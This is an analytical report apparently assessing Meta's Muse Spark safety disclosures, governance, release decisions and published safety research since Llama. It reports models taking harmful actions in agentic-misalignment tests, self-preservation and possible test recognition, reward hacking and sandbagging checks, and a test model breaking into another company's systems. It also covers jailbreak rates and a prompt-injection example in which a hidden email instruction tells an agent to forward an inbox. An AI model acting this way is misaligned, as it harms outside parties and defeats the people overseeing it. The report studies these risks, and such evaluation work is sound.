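Meta again rated the model without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons. It also couldn't rule out a high rating for cyberattacks, although one passage of its report describes the model as having demonstrated abilities at that level. The rating for loss of control stayed at moderate or lower. Meta rated the model with safeguards as moderate or lower risk in all three areas.

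| Test | What the score measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking challenges solved in a single attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| CyberGym | Known weaknesses in real software that the model can reproduce | 43.5% | 59.0% |
| CyScenarioBench | Attacks with several stages that it completes | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| BioTIER | Dangerous biology requests refused or answered safely | 98.0% | 97.7% |
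| Agentic Misalignment | Scenarios in which it takes a harmful action | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure to lie | 89.1% | 95.7% |

Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, so the model went from solving about 26 to about 37 of them. But each challenge is a puzzle with a known solution, while attacking a defended network takes many steps in the right order. On CyScenarioBench, which is closer to a real attack, Muse Spark 1.1 almost always failed, while GPT-5.5 succeeded 26.0% of the time. The Cybench score is a good enough reason for Meta's more cautious view, though Meta could have used the CyScenarioBench result to argue for a moderate rating.

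The published evidence is weaker for the lower rating after safeguards. In one test, attempts to get help with catastrophic cyberattacks worked 3.9% of the time, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.5. At that lower rate, an attacker who made 18 independent attempts would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. The rating therefore depends on Meta noticing and stopping people who keep trying, and, as in April, Meta doesn't describe all of the safeguards it uses to do this.

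In April, Meta focused on known chemical and biological weapons and put off a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help experts develop new biological ones. It planned to do the full assessment when a future release called for it, and noted that Muse Spark had no developer interface. Muse Spark 1.1 did have one. In its summary of the July results, Meta keeps the high rating for known weapons but doesn't give a separate conclusion for new biological ones.

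The fall in Agentic Misalignment is the most striking change. The April test had 234 scenarios, so if Meta used the same set again, the number with a harmful action fell from about 112 to two or three. Meta had said in April that it was working to reduce self-preservation, so better training may well explain the result.

Test recognition could also explain part of the result. Agentic Misalignment has been public since 2025, and the first Muse Spark flagged possible testing much more often on public tests than on private ones. Muse Spark 1.1 also scored 55.1%, up from 29.3%, on Google DeepMind's tests of situational awareness, a model's ability to identify what it is and where it is running. A model with more of this ability may be better at telling a fictional company from a real one. A low rate on new, unpublished scenarios would be stronger evidence that the model had become safer.

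Some of the other improvements are hard to measure exactly. In April, Meta reported that attacks on Muse Spark succeeded 44.6% of the time on StrongREJECT, but in July it listed 25.2% for the same model. Meta may have changed the test or its settings in between. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 0.5%, so the improvement is large either way. Safeguards also hinder ordinary users. In a test of agents, Muse Spark 1.1 refused 16.5% of harmless tasks.

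### Who approved each release

| Model | Date | Areas of possible high risk before safeguards | Decision-makers in the governance section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | Chemical and biological | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | June 3 | Chemical and biological | The same two posts |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | Chemical and biological; cyber | None |

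In April, Meta called the two officers the "key decision-makers" for the model's risk ratings. They coordinated with legal, policy, risk and compliance staff, and the review ended with sign-off on the ratings. Meta didn't say which officer gave the final approval for release, or whether they disagreed. In June, Meta mentioned both positions again as examples of the decision-makers who oversaw the work.

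The July report doesn't identify who approved the release of Muse Spark 1.1. Meta promises in the introduction to describe the process that led to the release, but the governance section mostly repeats the ratings and refers to the framework, in which Meta had promised details of its internal governance. The same two officers probably approved the release, and Meta may simply have shortened the text. But this was the first Muse release with a possible high rating in two areas and the first with a developer interface, so knowing who approved it would have been especially useful.

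Meta had also promised in April that future reports would include any relevant incidents and findings from pre-release trials. In July, it disclosed that a small group of outside users had tried Muse Spark 1.1 before launch, but the governance section doesn't include what Meta learned from them.

All three published reviews ended in approval, but that doesn't prove that the officers approve everything. Meta publishes these reports when it releases a model, so there might be no report on a model the officers had sent back for good.

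### The break-in disclosed in August

On August 5, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1. The model entered an unnamed company's systems and changed something inside them.

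An outside firm, Irregular, had been running the test with Meta. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* quotes a Meta spokesperson saying that a mistake by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet." Irregular agreed that the test environment was at fault but denied that the model had escaped from it or done anything sophisticated. It also said Anthropic had disclosed the same problem a week earlier.

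The Information's unnamed sources also blamed an error in the setup, so that part of the account is reasonably well supported. The rest depends more heavily on Meta, which has a reason to blame its contractor, and Irregular, which has a reason to play down what the model did. Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

The incident makes Meta's caution about the cyber rating look justified, because a model that almost always failed at multi-stage attacks in tests still got into a real company's systems. But the incident doesn't show that the public version's safeguards failed, since testers often use a version with fewer safeguards to find out what a model can do.

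The date of the test also matters, but Meta's quoted statements don't give it. If the test took place before July 9, the two officers approved a model that had already broken into a company, though they may not have known. If it was later, they had new evidence about a model already in use. A useful retrospective would include the date, when Meta's safety staff found out, and whether anyone reconsidered the rating.

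Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on the day it disclosed the incident, without waiting for the investigation to finish. That may have been reasonable, since a contractor's mistake doesn't make a new model more dangerous. But Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) gave the new model 54 points on its index of general ability, up from 51 for version 1.1, and Willison (2026) notes that the model's training included many long coding tasks. Models that are better at coding are often better at hacking too, so Meta had some reason to find out why the previous model had attacked a real company before releasing the next one.

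### Version 1.3 and the missing pause

On September 2, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 without its "max reasoning" mode, which it said would follow once it had finished additional safety testing (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). The mode's name suggests that it lets the model do the most reasoning about a problem, which could make the model more capable in dangerous areas as well as useful ones.

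This is the clearest public example of safety tests holding back part of a Muse model. Releasing the other modes first was a sensible compromise if Meta had already tested them properly. But Meta wrote that max reasoning was coming "shortly," so it evidently expected good results. It didn't say who asked for the tests or what result would have stopped the mode from launching.

No preparedness report is known for version 1.2 or 1.3. Meta may have treated both as minor updates that didn't need a new report.

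On the day of the 1.3 release, Wang told Axios that Meta, unlike other leading AI companies, hadn't yet had to pause work over safety. He said its extra investment in safety was meant to avoid hitting "any of the guardrails." If that worked, the lack of a pause is good news. But Meta may also have needed fewer pauses because its models were less capable. In August, Artificial Analysis had given Claude Opus 5 a score of 61 and Muse Spark 1.2 a score of 54. A company with a higher tolerance for risk would also pause less often, and an outsider can't tell from Wang's statement which of these explanations apply.

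### The delay of the Muse agent

Two weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's decision to delay Muse by several months to strengthen its safety and security, Kanchwala reports in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*. He meant the Muse agent, not the Muse Spark models. His statement is compatible with Wang's if Wang meant that Meta had never stopped developing a model and Zuckerberg meant that it had delayed launching a product.

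The executives' account of the delay has some support beyond their own word. The Indian Express report on Zuckerberg's decision to end the delay also attributes the delay to safety concerns.

It isn't publicly known who asked for the delay. If the Director of Alignment and Risk asked for it over the product managers' objections, the delay is strong evidence that safety staff could stop a launch. It shows little about their authority if the engineers asked for more time because the agent wasn't finished.

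The case is harder to interpret because Zuckerberg himself argued that people wouldn't adopt agents that act against their intentions, and that companies could be liable for harm. An agent that changes a password without permission, as Muse reportedly did in a test, is both unsafe and a bad product, so Meta had commercial reasons to fix it before launch. Similarly, product teams had accepted the Responsible AI team's advice when it also made the product better. The release rules would face a harder test if a safeguard made Muse less popular.

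Zuckerberg was also arguing against calls for the industry to pause work on more capable models, so he had an interest in showing that companies already take enough care. He added that MSL works with outside evaluators in several areas. Apollo's tests of Muse Spark and Irregular's work support that claim, although being hired doesn't give an evaluator any say over a release.

He also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving users rather than to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. That claim is harder to check. According to Expansión, Wang said in November that Zuckerberg had asked AI labs, including Meta's own, to use most of their computing power this way, which is weaker than a commitment. Neither account includes figures.

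### Wang's essay of November 2026

Before his remarks about computing power, Wang had published an essay on X arguing that society shouldn't accept a "handover" to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Free Press Journal reported that he thought the industry would probably have to depart from its "default path," but he didn't say whether Meta was on that path.

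Expansión reports that the essay proposed no specific changes and that social media users questioned it because Wang himself is part of the race to build superintelligence. When Wang defended Meta's safety decisions on November 23, he cited the delay of Muse, as Zuckerberg had, and gave no second case of Meta choosing to wait.

The essay is still relevant to future releases because Wang has the final say on frontier models. In April, Meta based Muse Spark's loss-of-control rating partly on the finding that the model wasn't good enough at research to speed up AI development faster than people could evaluate it. Wang wrote in the essay that he expected AI models to automate AI research. If he is right, Meta won't be able to rely on that finding for much longer, and he will have to decide whether to release models without it. He hasn't named a test result that would make him refuse, which makes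 it harder to hold him to his warning.

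## What Meta's model reports disclose about safety, from Llama to Muse

Llama was Meta's main family of AI models before Muse. Meta shared the weights of the main Llama models, at first only with approved researchers, and usually published a technical paper with a few pages on safety. By 2026 it was writing separate safety reports of up to 156 pages. Disclosure didn't grow steadily, though, or for every kind of harm.

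Touvron and colleagues described the first model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023. *Llama 2* followed in July 2023 and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* in July 2024. Meta is not known to have published a comparable paper for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025 with a model card, a short description that accompanies a model. The three Muse reports date from April, June and July 2026.

| Question | LLaMA | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 4 | Muse reports |
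|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages on safety | 2 or 3 | About 12, plus appendices | About 10 | A short part of the model card | About 156, 28 and 100 |
| Risks covered | Bias, toxic language, false claims | Crime, hate, unqualified advice | Similar harms, plus cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, child safety | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, model behavior |
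| Test methods | Public benchmarks | Red teaming, human raters, benchmarks | Uplift studies, red teaming, benchmarks | Expert-designed tests, red teaming | Mostly automated tests, some red teaming |
| Outside testers | None named | Contractors and vendors | Unnamed experts | None named | Apollo Research, Gray Swan and others |
| Before and after safeguards | Before only | Both, for safety training | Both, for a filter | No figures | Both, as risk ratings |
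| Reason for release | Helps researchers study such models | Saves others from training similar models | Low added risk of weapons attacks | No plausible route to a cyber catastrophe | Remaining risk is moderate or lower |
| Admitted gaps | Tests can't show all the risks | Limited prompts, mostly English data | Other languages, skilled attackers | Tests can't cover every situation | Test recognition, new biological weapons |

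Page counts are a rough guide at best. Meta's July report has 43 pages on the model's behavior, and 27 cover open-ended exploration, including personality tests and interviews about the model's moral status. It's hard to see which answer would have stopped the release, though the research may be worthwhile. The tests for catastrophic risk take up 35 pages, down from 56 in April.

### Llama 2's human red teaming

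LLaMA was a base model, which continues a text but has had no training in refusing requests. When Meta compared it with the base version of Llama 2, an automatic measure classed 24.6% of the largest Llama 2 model's outputs as toxic, up from 21.8% for the largest LLaMA. Meta suspected this was because it had chosen not to filter the training data aggressively. It had left toxic text in partly so that others could use the model to detect hate speech, and it warned them to add safety training before using the base model in a product.

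Meta then trained a chat version to refuse harmful requests. Annotators wrote prompts that combined a type of risk, such as self-harm, with a method of attack, such as role play. To test the effect of this training, Meta built six versions of the model, using anywhere from none to all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. The versions trained on more examples handled dangerous prompts better and stayed about as helpful. But Meta measured this with its own scoring models, which it had trained on the same kind of human ratings as the chatbot.

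More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, with experience in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Meta measured how many prompts per person per hour led the model to give an answer that broke Meta's rules. For the smallest model, the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attacks and retraining.

This rate is easy to understand, but it depends on the testers as well as the model. If the same people use the same tricks in a fourth round, the rate will fall even if a newcomer could still get past the model's safeguards in minutes. An insult also counts as much in the rate as advice on making a bomb.

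Meta also tested each new version on the prompts that had worked against the previous one, and on average the new version rejected about 90% of them. So Meta fixed most of what the red team found, though an attacker might get past the fixes just by rewording a prompt.

For the final comparison with other models, Meta used about 2,000 hostile prompts. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer counted as a violation if most of them gave it a 1 or a 2. The share of violations is easier to compare between models than the hourly rate, because every model gets the same prompts. Meta acknowledged that its rating guidelines probably favored its own model, since it had trained the model to follow similar rules.

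Meta also tested whether the model refused harmless requests. It wrote 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack," a kind of candy. After training on all the safety examples, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but a much larger share of the 210 that sounded dangerous.

### Llama 3's uplift studies

For Llama 3, Meta gave people difficult tasks with and without the model to test whether its answers helped them. Red teaming can show that a model gives a forbidden answer, but not whether the answer helps anyone.

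In the study of cyberattacks, 62 Meta volunteers, half experts in hacking and half novices, tried to break into simulated systems. They attempted one challenge with only internet access, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Meta counted how many phases of the attack they completed and found no significant improvement for either group.

Everyone worked without the model first, so the comparison is harder to interpret. Practice may have helped people in the second challenge, and tiredness may have held them back. The second challenge could also have been slightly harder. If half the volunteers had started with the model, and half of each group had started with each challenge, these effects would mostly have canceled out.

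The study of chemical and biological weapons had a better design in this respect, because it compared separate teams. Teams of two people, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, hundreds of relevant scientific papers and tools for running code.

Specialists scored each plan on how the team would obtain, produce, weaponize and deliver the agent, considering factors such as scientific accuracy and the chance of avoiding detection. To reduce individual bias, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts typically revise their scores after seeing the others' anonymous scores. The teams with Llama 3 did not do significantly better than those without it. This was true for both of the larger models and for both chemical and biological weapons. Meta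 concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

A result like this rules out a large benefit more convincingly than a small one. If 30% of novices could complete a phase of a cyberattack alone and 50% could with the model, that would be a serious increase, but a study with 31 people in each of two separate groups would find a statistically significant difference only about 36% of the time. Meta tested the same 31 novices twice, which can make a study more sensitive, but the sample is still small.

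For the weapons study, Meta calculated beforehand how many teams it needed and concluded that it had enough. Its account of the study omits the number of teams and the smallest improvement the study could reliably have detected. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether "no significant uplift" means the model probably added less than 5% to a plan's score or less than 40%.

The study also tested planning over a single day. A real group might spend months and get stuck in the laboratory, where a chatbot could help with a failed experiment. But a plan that impresses specialists may fail in practice, so a significant improvement in scores wouldn't have proved that Llama 3 made attacks easier.

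Meta also let Llama 3 attempt a simulated ransomware attack on its own. The model found open network ports but never got into the target machine in 20 attempts with one version and 23 with a larger one. A model that succeeded one time in ten would still fail 23 times in a row about 9% of the time, so these runs can't rule out occasional success. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's companion paper on cyber risks, recommended that cloud companies run the model with Llama Guard 3, a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. The filter can work when a company hosts the model for customers, but a criminal with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

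A null result is riskier to rely on when a model's weights are open. Meta tested Llama 3 with the tools available in 2024, but people who downloaded it can still connect it to better tools or retrain it on hacking manuals. Meta can't recall the model if the conclusion later becomes wrong.

The chemical and biological tests Meta lists for Muse Spark are exam-style questions, laboratory problems and tasks for AI agents. The list includes no study with volunteers, which would give better evidence of what a real person could do with the model. Meta was still more cautious than it had been with Llama 3, when it found no proof of added danger and called the risk low. It rated Muse Spark without safeguards as high risk because it couldn't rule the danger out.

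### What was missing for Llama 4

For Llama 4, Meta published much less about its safety tests than it had for Llama 3. In the model card, Meta wrote that its tests found no risk that could plausibly enable a cyber catastrophe. For chemical and biological weapons, it described the kinds of tests it ran but not the results. It published no safety scores or sample sizes that would let a reader judge the strength of either set of tests.

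Outsiders could download Llama 4 and test it themselves, which partly made up for this. But they couldn't find out what Meta had known before the release or what test results it had required.

The lack of a paper also made another dispute harder to settle. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that critics alleged answers from public benchmarks had got into Llama 4's training data. Fortune (2026) quotes a former Meta AI executive who denied at the time that the company had trained on test sets. The allegations concerned the model's general abilities, not its safety, but a detailed account of the training data and tests would have helped in assessing both.

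### What the Muse reports added and left out

The Muse reports are in several ways the most open Meta has published. In the Llama 3 paper, Meta hid the names of the rivals in its general safety comparison because outsiders couldn't repeat its internal tests. The Muse reports name rivals, even where Muse Spark does badly. On one privacy test in April, for example, Muse Spark disclosed most of a user's details in at least one inappropriate context, while GPT-5.4 disclosed about one in twenty.

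Meta also tested a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark without safety training. This is useful because a model's refusal to answer any question about viruses can be mistaken for an inability to answer. Meta compared that version with the normal model and the finished product, which shows more of what each layer of protection contributes.

Meta became less open about everyday harms. The Llama 3 paper reported how much a filter, Llama Guard 3, reduced violations in each of 13 categories. When the filter checked both questions and answers, violations fell by 59% for child sexual exploitation and by 62% for suicide and self-harm. These are relative figures, so the first could mean a fall from 10% to about 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. They do show which categories the filter handled less well. Across all categories, the filter also roughly doubled the rate at which the model refused harmless requests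 in English.

In April 2026 Meta wrote that it had tested Meta AI against its content policies in many languages but wouldn't provide quantitative results. It had set its own limits for acceptable performance, partly by looking at competing systems, and made sure the product met them. If the competitors were bad at protecting teenagers, these limits could be too lenient. The July report's table of contents has no section on content safety.

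The Muse reports include the model's results on questions about dangerous pathogens, but not how often Meta AI breaks the rules that protect minors. That omission is unfortunate after the 2025 controversy over Meta's chatbot standards.

As with the StrongREJECT attacks, Meta gave two different average scores for the original Muse Spark on a set of biological design tasks, 46.2 in April and 39.2 in July. The new version scored 55.2, an improvement of either 9 or 16 points depending on which earlier score is used. The July report doesn't mention the discrepancy.

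### Why disclosure fell and rose again

The Llama 3 paper came out eight months after Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, so the breakup does not easily explain the fall in disclosure. Meta also listed experts in responsible AI among that model's red team. Later departures may have hurt the work on Llama 4, though no public count shows it. The staff changes fit the later rise better, since Meta created MSL after Llama 4 and the division's preparedness team signs the Muse reports.

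The end of open release can't explain the fall either, because Llama 4 was still open, but the change may have contributed to the rise. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) notes that the new model was proprietary, so outsiders couldn't inspect its weights and had to rely more on what Meta told them. But Meta could just as easily have kept the model closed and told them nothing.

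California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026, between the releases of the two models. It requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, and the largest developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Meta didn't give a figure for Muse Spark in its launch post. If the model was above that limit, Meta had to publish a report, but a much shorter one would probably have been enough.

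Competition may explain the length. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long reports on their own models, and Meta copied some of their figures into its tables. Meta also had a reputation to repair. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as the most tangible product of the reorganization after "the Llama 4 fiasco." But competition can also make a company release a model in a hurry, without a paper, so competition alone could explain either change.

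The new law and the new team are the explanations that best fit the timing. If the law is the main reason, Meta will report on the models it is required to cover and say less about the others. If the team's own standards matter more, smaller releases should get careful reports too.

### Late and missing reports

In April Meta promised further reports if it used Muse Spark in substantially different settings or released versions that might carry different risks.

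| Model | Release in 2026 | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 8 | Dated April 28 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Gradual, announced April 8 | Dated June 3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 9 | Dated July 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 5 | None known |
| Muse Glimmer | August 10 | Model card, which refers to a further report |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2 | None known |

The first report is dated 20 days after the model became available. Meta wrote in its launch post that the full results were available, so it may have published an earlier version of the report or edited the post later. The second delay is harder to measure because Meta said on April 8 that it was releasing Contemplating mode gradually. The report on that mode is dated eight weeks after the announcement, so anyone who got the mode in April had it well before outsiders could read about its risks.

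The report on version 1.1 was on time. When a report comes out with a model, customers can consider it before they build anything, and outside researchers can object while few people depend on the product.

Meta didn't clearly break its promise with versions 1.2 and 1.3, because it decides whether a version might carry different risks. Still, Meta isn't known to have published the results of its extra safety tests on version 1.3's max reasoning mode. A page explaining why the earlier assessment still applied would have taken little effort.

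Muse Glimmer is a smaller model that Meta derived from Muse Spark. Anyone can download it, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that it can run on a personal computer. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, explains that Glimmer isn't a frontier model under Meta's framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The preparedness team assessed it anyway and rated it as moderate or lower risk in all three areas.

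The team tested Glimmer's knowledge of chemistry and biology, and the card gives six of the scores. A larger open model, Kimi K3, did better on all six, which supports Meta's view that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. The team inferred the other two ratings, without testing for them, from Muse Spark, which had received the same ratings and was stronger overall.

That inference may not hold for attackers who retrain the model. Meta left them out of its assessment of Muse Spark because they couldn't get its weights, but they can get Glimmer's. A model that is weaker on average might become better at one kind of hacking after somebody trains it for that, and the card mentions no test of this. Hugging Face, which hosts the files, counted more than 136,000 downloads of one version in a month.

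The same problem would be more serious for a larger model. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported that Meta also planned an open release of Muse Spark 1.2. The previous version had a high risk rating for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and people with the weights can remove safeguards. The July report wouldn't be enough to justify the open release, since Meta based the report on a model that customers could reach only through its own servers.

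Meta has only partly kept its promise to publish a model spec and the results of tests against it. In April it tested Muse Spark against an internal specification. In July it published a list of behavioral principles and tested how well Muse Spark 1.1 followed them, including when two principles conflicted, which partly fulfills the promise to publish results. Meta isn't known to have published the specification itself, and high scores are hard to interpret without it, because a model can score well by following a bad rule.

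## How much safety research Meta publishes

Each of Meta's model reports covers one model, while research papers can offer methods, tests and tools that people elsewhere apply to other models. Some people who follow AI safety think Meta does little of this research. In *how much of ai labs research is safety*, Finke writes that his social circle generally ranks Meta below Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and about level with Mistral and xAI, for the resources it devotes to making AI go well.

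The best recent count supports that view. It includes nine safety papers from Meta and 46 from Anthropic, from the start of 2023 to May 2026. But it defines safety research narrowly, and much of what Meta publishes is borderline or falls outside that definition.

### Narrow and broad definitions

The count comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute counts research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. This includes mechanistic interpretability (working out from a model's internal calculations how it reaches an answer), scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) and tests for dangerous abilities. The institute leaves out model cards, papers on hallucination and research aimed mainly at making models more capable.

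*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a much broader definition. It counts any technical or policy research that reduces harm from AI or makes AI more reliable, before or after release. Its eight categories include bias, privacy and the effects of products on users.

A narrow definition makes sense for judging whether a company is preparing for very capable AI. A paper on sexist job advertisements, however good, won't help anyone supervise a model that hides its intentions. The broad definition is better for judging research on the harms Meta's products have already caused. In more than five years of research from five companies and six universities, Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

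### Purple Llama and the tools for agents

Meta started Purple Llama in December 2023 with a filter and a set of security tests. The filter, Llama Guard, is a language model trained to classify conversations. A developer gives it a message and a list of forbidden subjects. It labels the message safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, lists the forbidden subjects involved.

The developer can run this check on both the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply. Checking the reply matters because a harmless-looking prompt, such as a request for the next chapter of a thriller, can produce a working recipe for a bomb. The developer can also change the list of subjects. A homework app for children might add dating, which an app for adults would allow.

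The first CyberSecEval tests measured how often models that write code help with a cyberattack when asked, and how often they write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. For example, if a programmer asks for a search box that looks up customers by name, the model might write code that puts whatever the user types straight into a database command. An attacker could then type a command instead of a name and copy the whole customer list. Later editions added tests for prompt injection and for whether models refuse harmless security questions.

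In 2025 Meta released LlamaFirewall, which protects AI agents in three ways. One part scans incoming text for attempts to take over the agent. Another uses a second language model to compare the agent's reasoning and planned actions with what the user asked for. The third checks any code the agent writes for common security mistakes.

Suppose an agent is summarizing someone's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The first part may detect the instruction from its wording. If it doesn't, the second may flag forwarding the inbox as unrelated to summarizing it.

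Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two," from October 2025, unless a person supervises it, an agent should have at most two of these three abilities in one session: reading text from untrusted sources, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating with the outside world. The email agent in the example has all three. If its designers remove its ability to send anything, the hidden instruction can't make it send the inbox to the stranger, even if nobody spots the attack.

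The rule is easy to apply, but it mainly protects against attackers. Nobody had attacked OpenClaw when it deleted Summer Yue's emails. A confirmation step like the one she had asked for works better when ordinary software enforces it.

Meta had a commercial reason to give these tools away. Companies that downloaded Llama had to make their own products safe, and free filters made Llama easier to adopt. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) expect incentives such as usefulness to a company's own products, reputation and regulation to shape which safety research it does. This commercial motive doesn't make the tools less valuable, but it may help explain why Meta is better known for them than for research on deceptive models.

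### Alignment papers from FAIR and MSL

Meta's researchers have also published work since 2025 on changing or understanding the model itself. *Meta SecAlign* (2025), by researchers at FAIR and the University of California, Berkeley, describes how to train a model to resist prompt injection. The model is trained on examples in which a document contains a planted instruction, and learns to prefer the answer that ignores it. The team released the trained models so that others could attack them.

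*The Alignment Waltz* (2025), from MSL and Johns Hopkins University, uses two models. One answers the user, while the other suggests a correction if the answer is unsafe or refuses a harmless request. The researchers train the two together and reward the second when its advice improves the answer.

FAIR's *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) is closer to interpretability. The researchers traced which internal features of a Llama model influenced each step of its reasoning, then trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from the patterns of influence. In principle, a similar method could help detect a model whose written reasoning differs from what it is really doing, but the paper deals with unintentional mistakes.

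MSL's safety team has published most of its work on deceptive behavior in the Muse reports. In April 2026, for example, Meta tested Muse Spark for reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). It used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 never cheated, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 2.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.8%. The team also looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and didn't find enough evidence that Muse Spark did this unprompted.

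MSL took several of its tests from rivals. Anthropic published Agentic Misalignment, the test on which Muse Spark did badly in April. Google DeepMind developed the stealth tests in the same report. If those companies had kept the tests private, MSL would have had to build its own or release the model knowing less about it.

### How the definition changes the total

The table applies both definitions to eight of Meta's publications. The answers are judgements about how the definitions would apply, since Strauss and colleagues collected papers only up to March 2025.

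| Publication | Kind of work | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama Guard* (2023) | Filter | No | Yes |
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) | Tests of hacking ability | Yes | Yes |
| *LlamaFirewall* (2025) | Protection for agents | Debatable | Yes |
| "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) | Design rule in a blog post | No | Debatable |
| *Meta SecAlign* (2025) | Robustness | Debatable | Yes |
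| *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) | Alignment training | Debatable | Yes |
| *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) | Interpretability | Debatable | Yes |
| Muse Spark report (2026) | Tests of one model | No | Probably not |

Meta's total could be anywhere from one to seven safety publications, depending on how broadly safety research is defined. Even the broad definition probably excludes the Muse Spark report, because Strauss and colleagues left out the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models. The report contains more evidence about deceptive behavior than any of the seven publications, so a count of papers can miss some of Meta's most relevant work.

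### What the counts found

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled most of the data behind the narrow count. His list runs to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| January–May 2026 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
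| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 |

Meta's total is about a third of OpenAI's and a fifth of Anthropic's. Alibaba has four papers, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none, so Meta is well ahead of the other companies outside the top three.

The yearly figures show how strict the list is. It counts no Meta papers for 2023, although Meta released both Llama Guard and the first CyberSecEval paper that December. It counts one for 2025, so at least three of the four 2025 papers in the previous table are missing. Stein-Perlman and the institute may have judged the missing papers irrelevant to extreme risks or overlooked them.

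Adding those three would raise Meta's 2025 total from one to four and cut Anthropic's lead from 20:1 to 5:1. But a fair recount would apply the same generous standard to Anthropic, whose total would probably rise too.

Meta's numbers are also too small to show a trend. If it published an average of three such papers a year at random times, it would publish one or none in about 20% of years and five or more in about 18%. The fall from five in 2024 to one in 2025 could easily be chance, though chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between nine and 46.

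Strauss and colleagues are the main source for a broad count, but their work doesn't settle how much safety research Meta publishes. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 11 institutions between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched by keyword for possible papers, then used an AI model to select the ones that belonged. If half of a paper's authors worked at one company, that company got credit for half a paper.

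The paper breaks down safety papers by company only in charts, and its table counts all of Meta's research on generative AI, including work outside safety. The table lists 64 papers for Meta, the same as for OpenAI, compared with 62 for Anthropic and 969 for Google DeepMind. Across the five companies, about 16% of the papers dealt with safety and reliability. At that rate Meta would have about ten such papers, but nothing shows that Meta's share matched the average.

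The figure of 64 is probably too low. Strauss and colleagues supplemented a research database with papers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's, and they acknowledge that this probably understates corporate research. Meta has long published a lot of research. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) used a sample of 3,329 works by Meta from 2010 to 2023, compared with 755 by DeepMind and 163 by OpenAI. So a general reluctance to publish can't explain Meta's low count on extreme risks, at least up to 2023.

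Other surveys left Meta out. Delaney and colleagues studied 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They chose those three as arguably the leading developers of advanced AI, but noted that Meta would also qualify on some criteria. Finke measured what share of the same three companies' output was about safety. He skipped other companies because he considered them "less important" and they had no similarly tidy lists of publications.

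Neither reason concerns the quality of Meta's research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) does include Meta among the organizations whose papers it uses to represent AI safety, but its list of organizations doesn't give paper totals. Meta's absence from a chart of safety research doesn't necessarily mean it published none.

### A count that others could repeat

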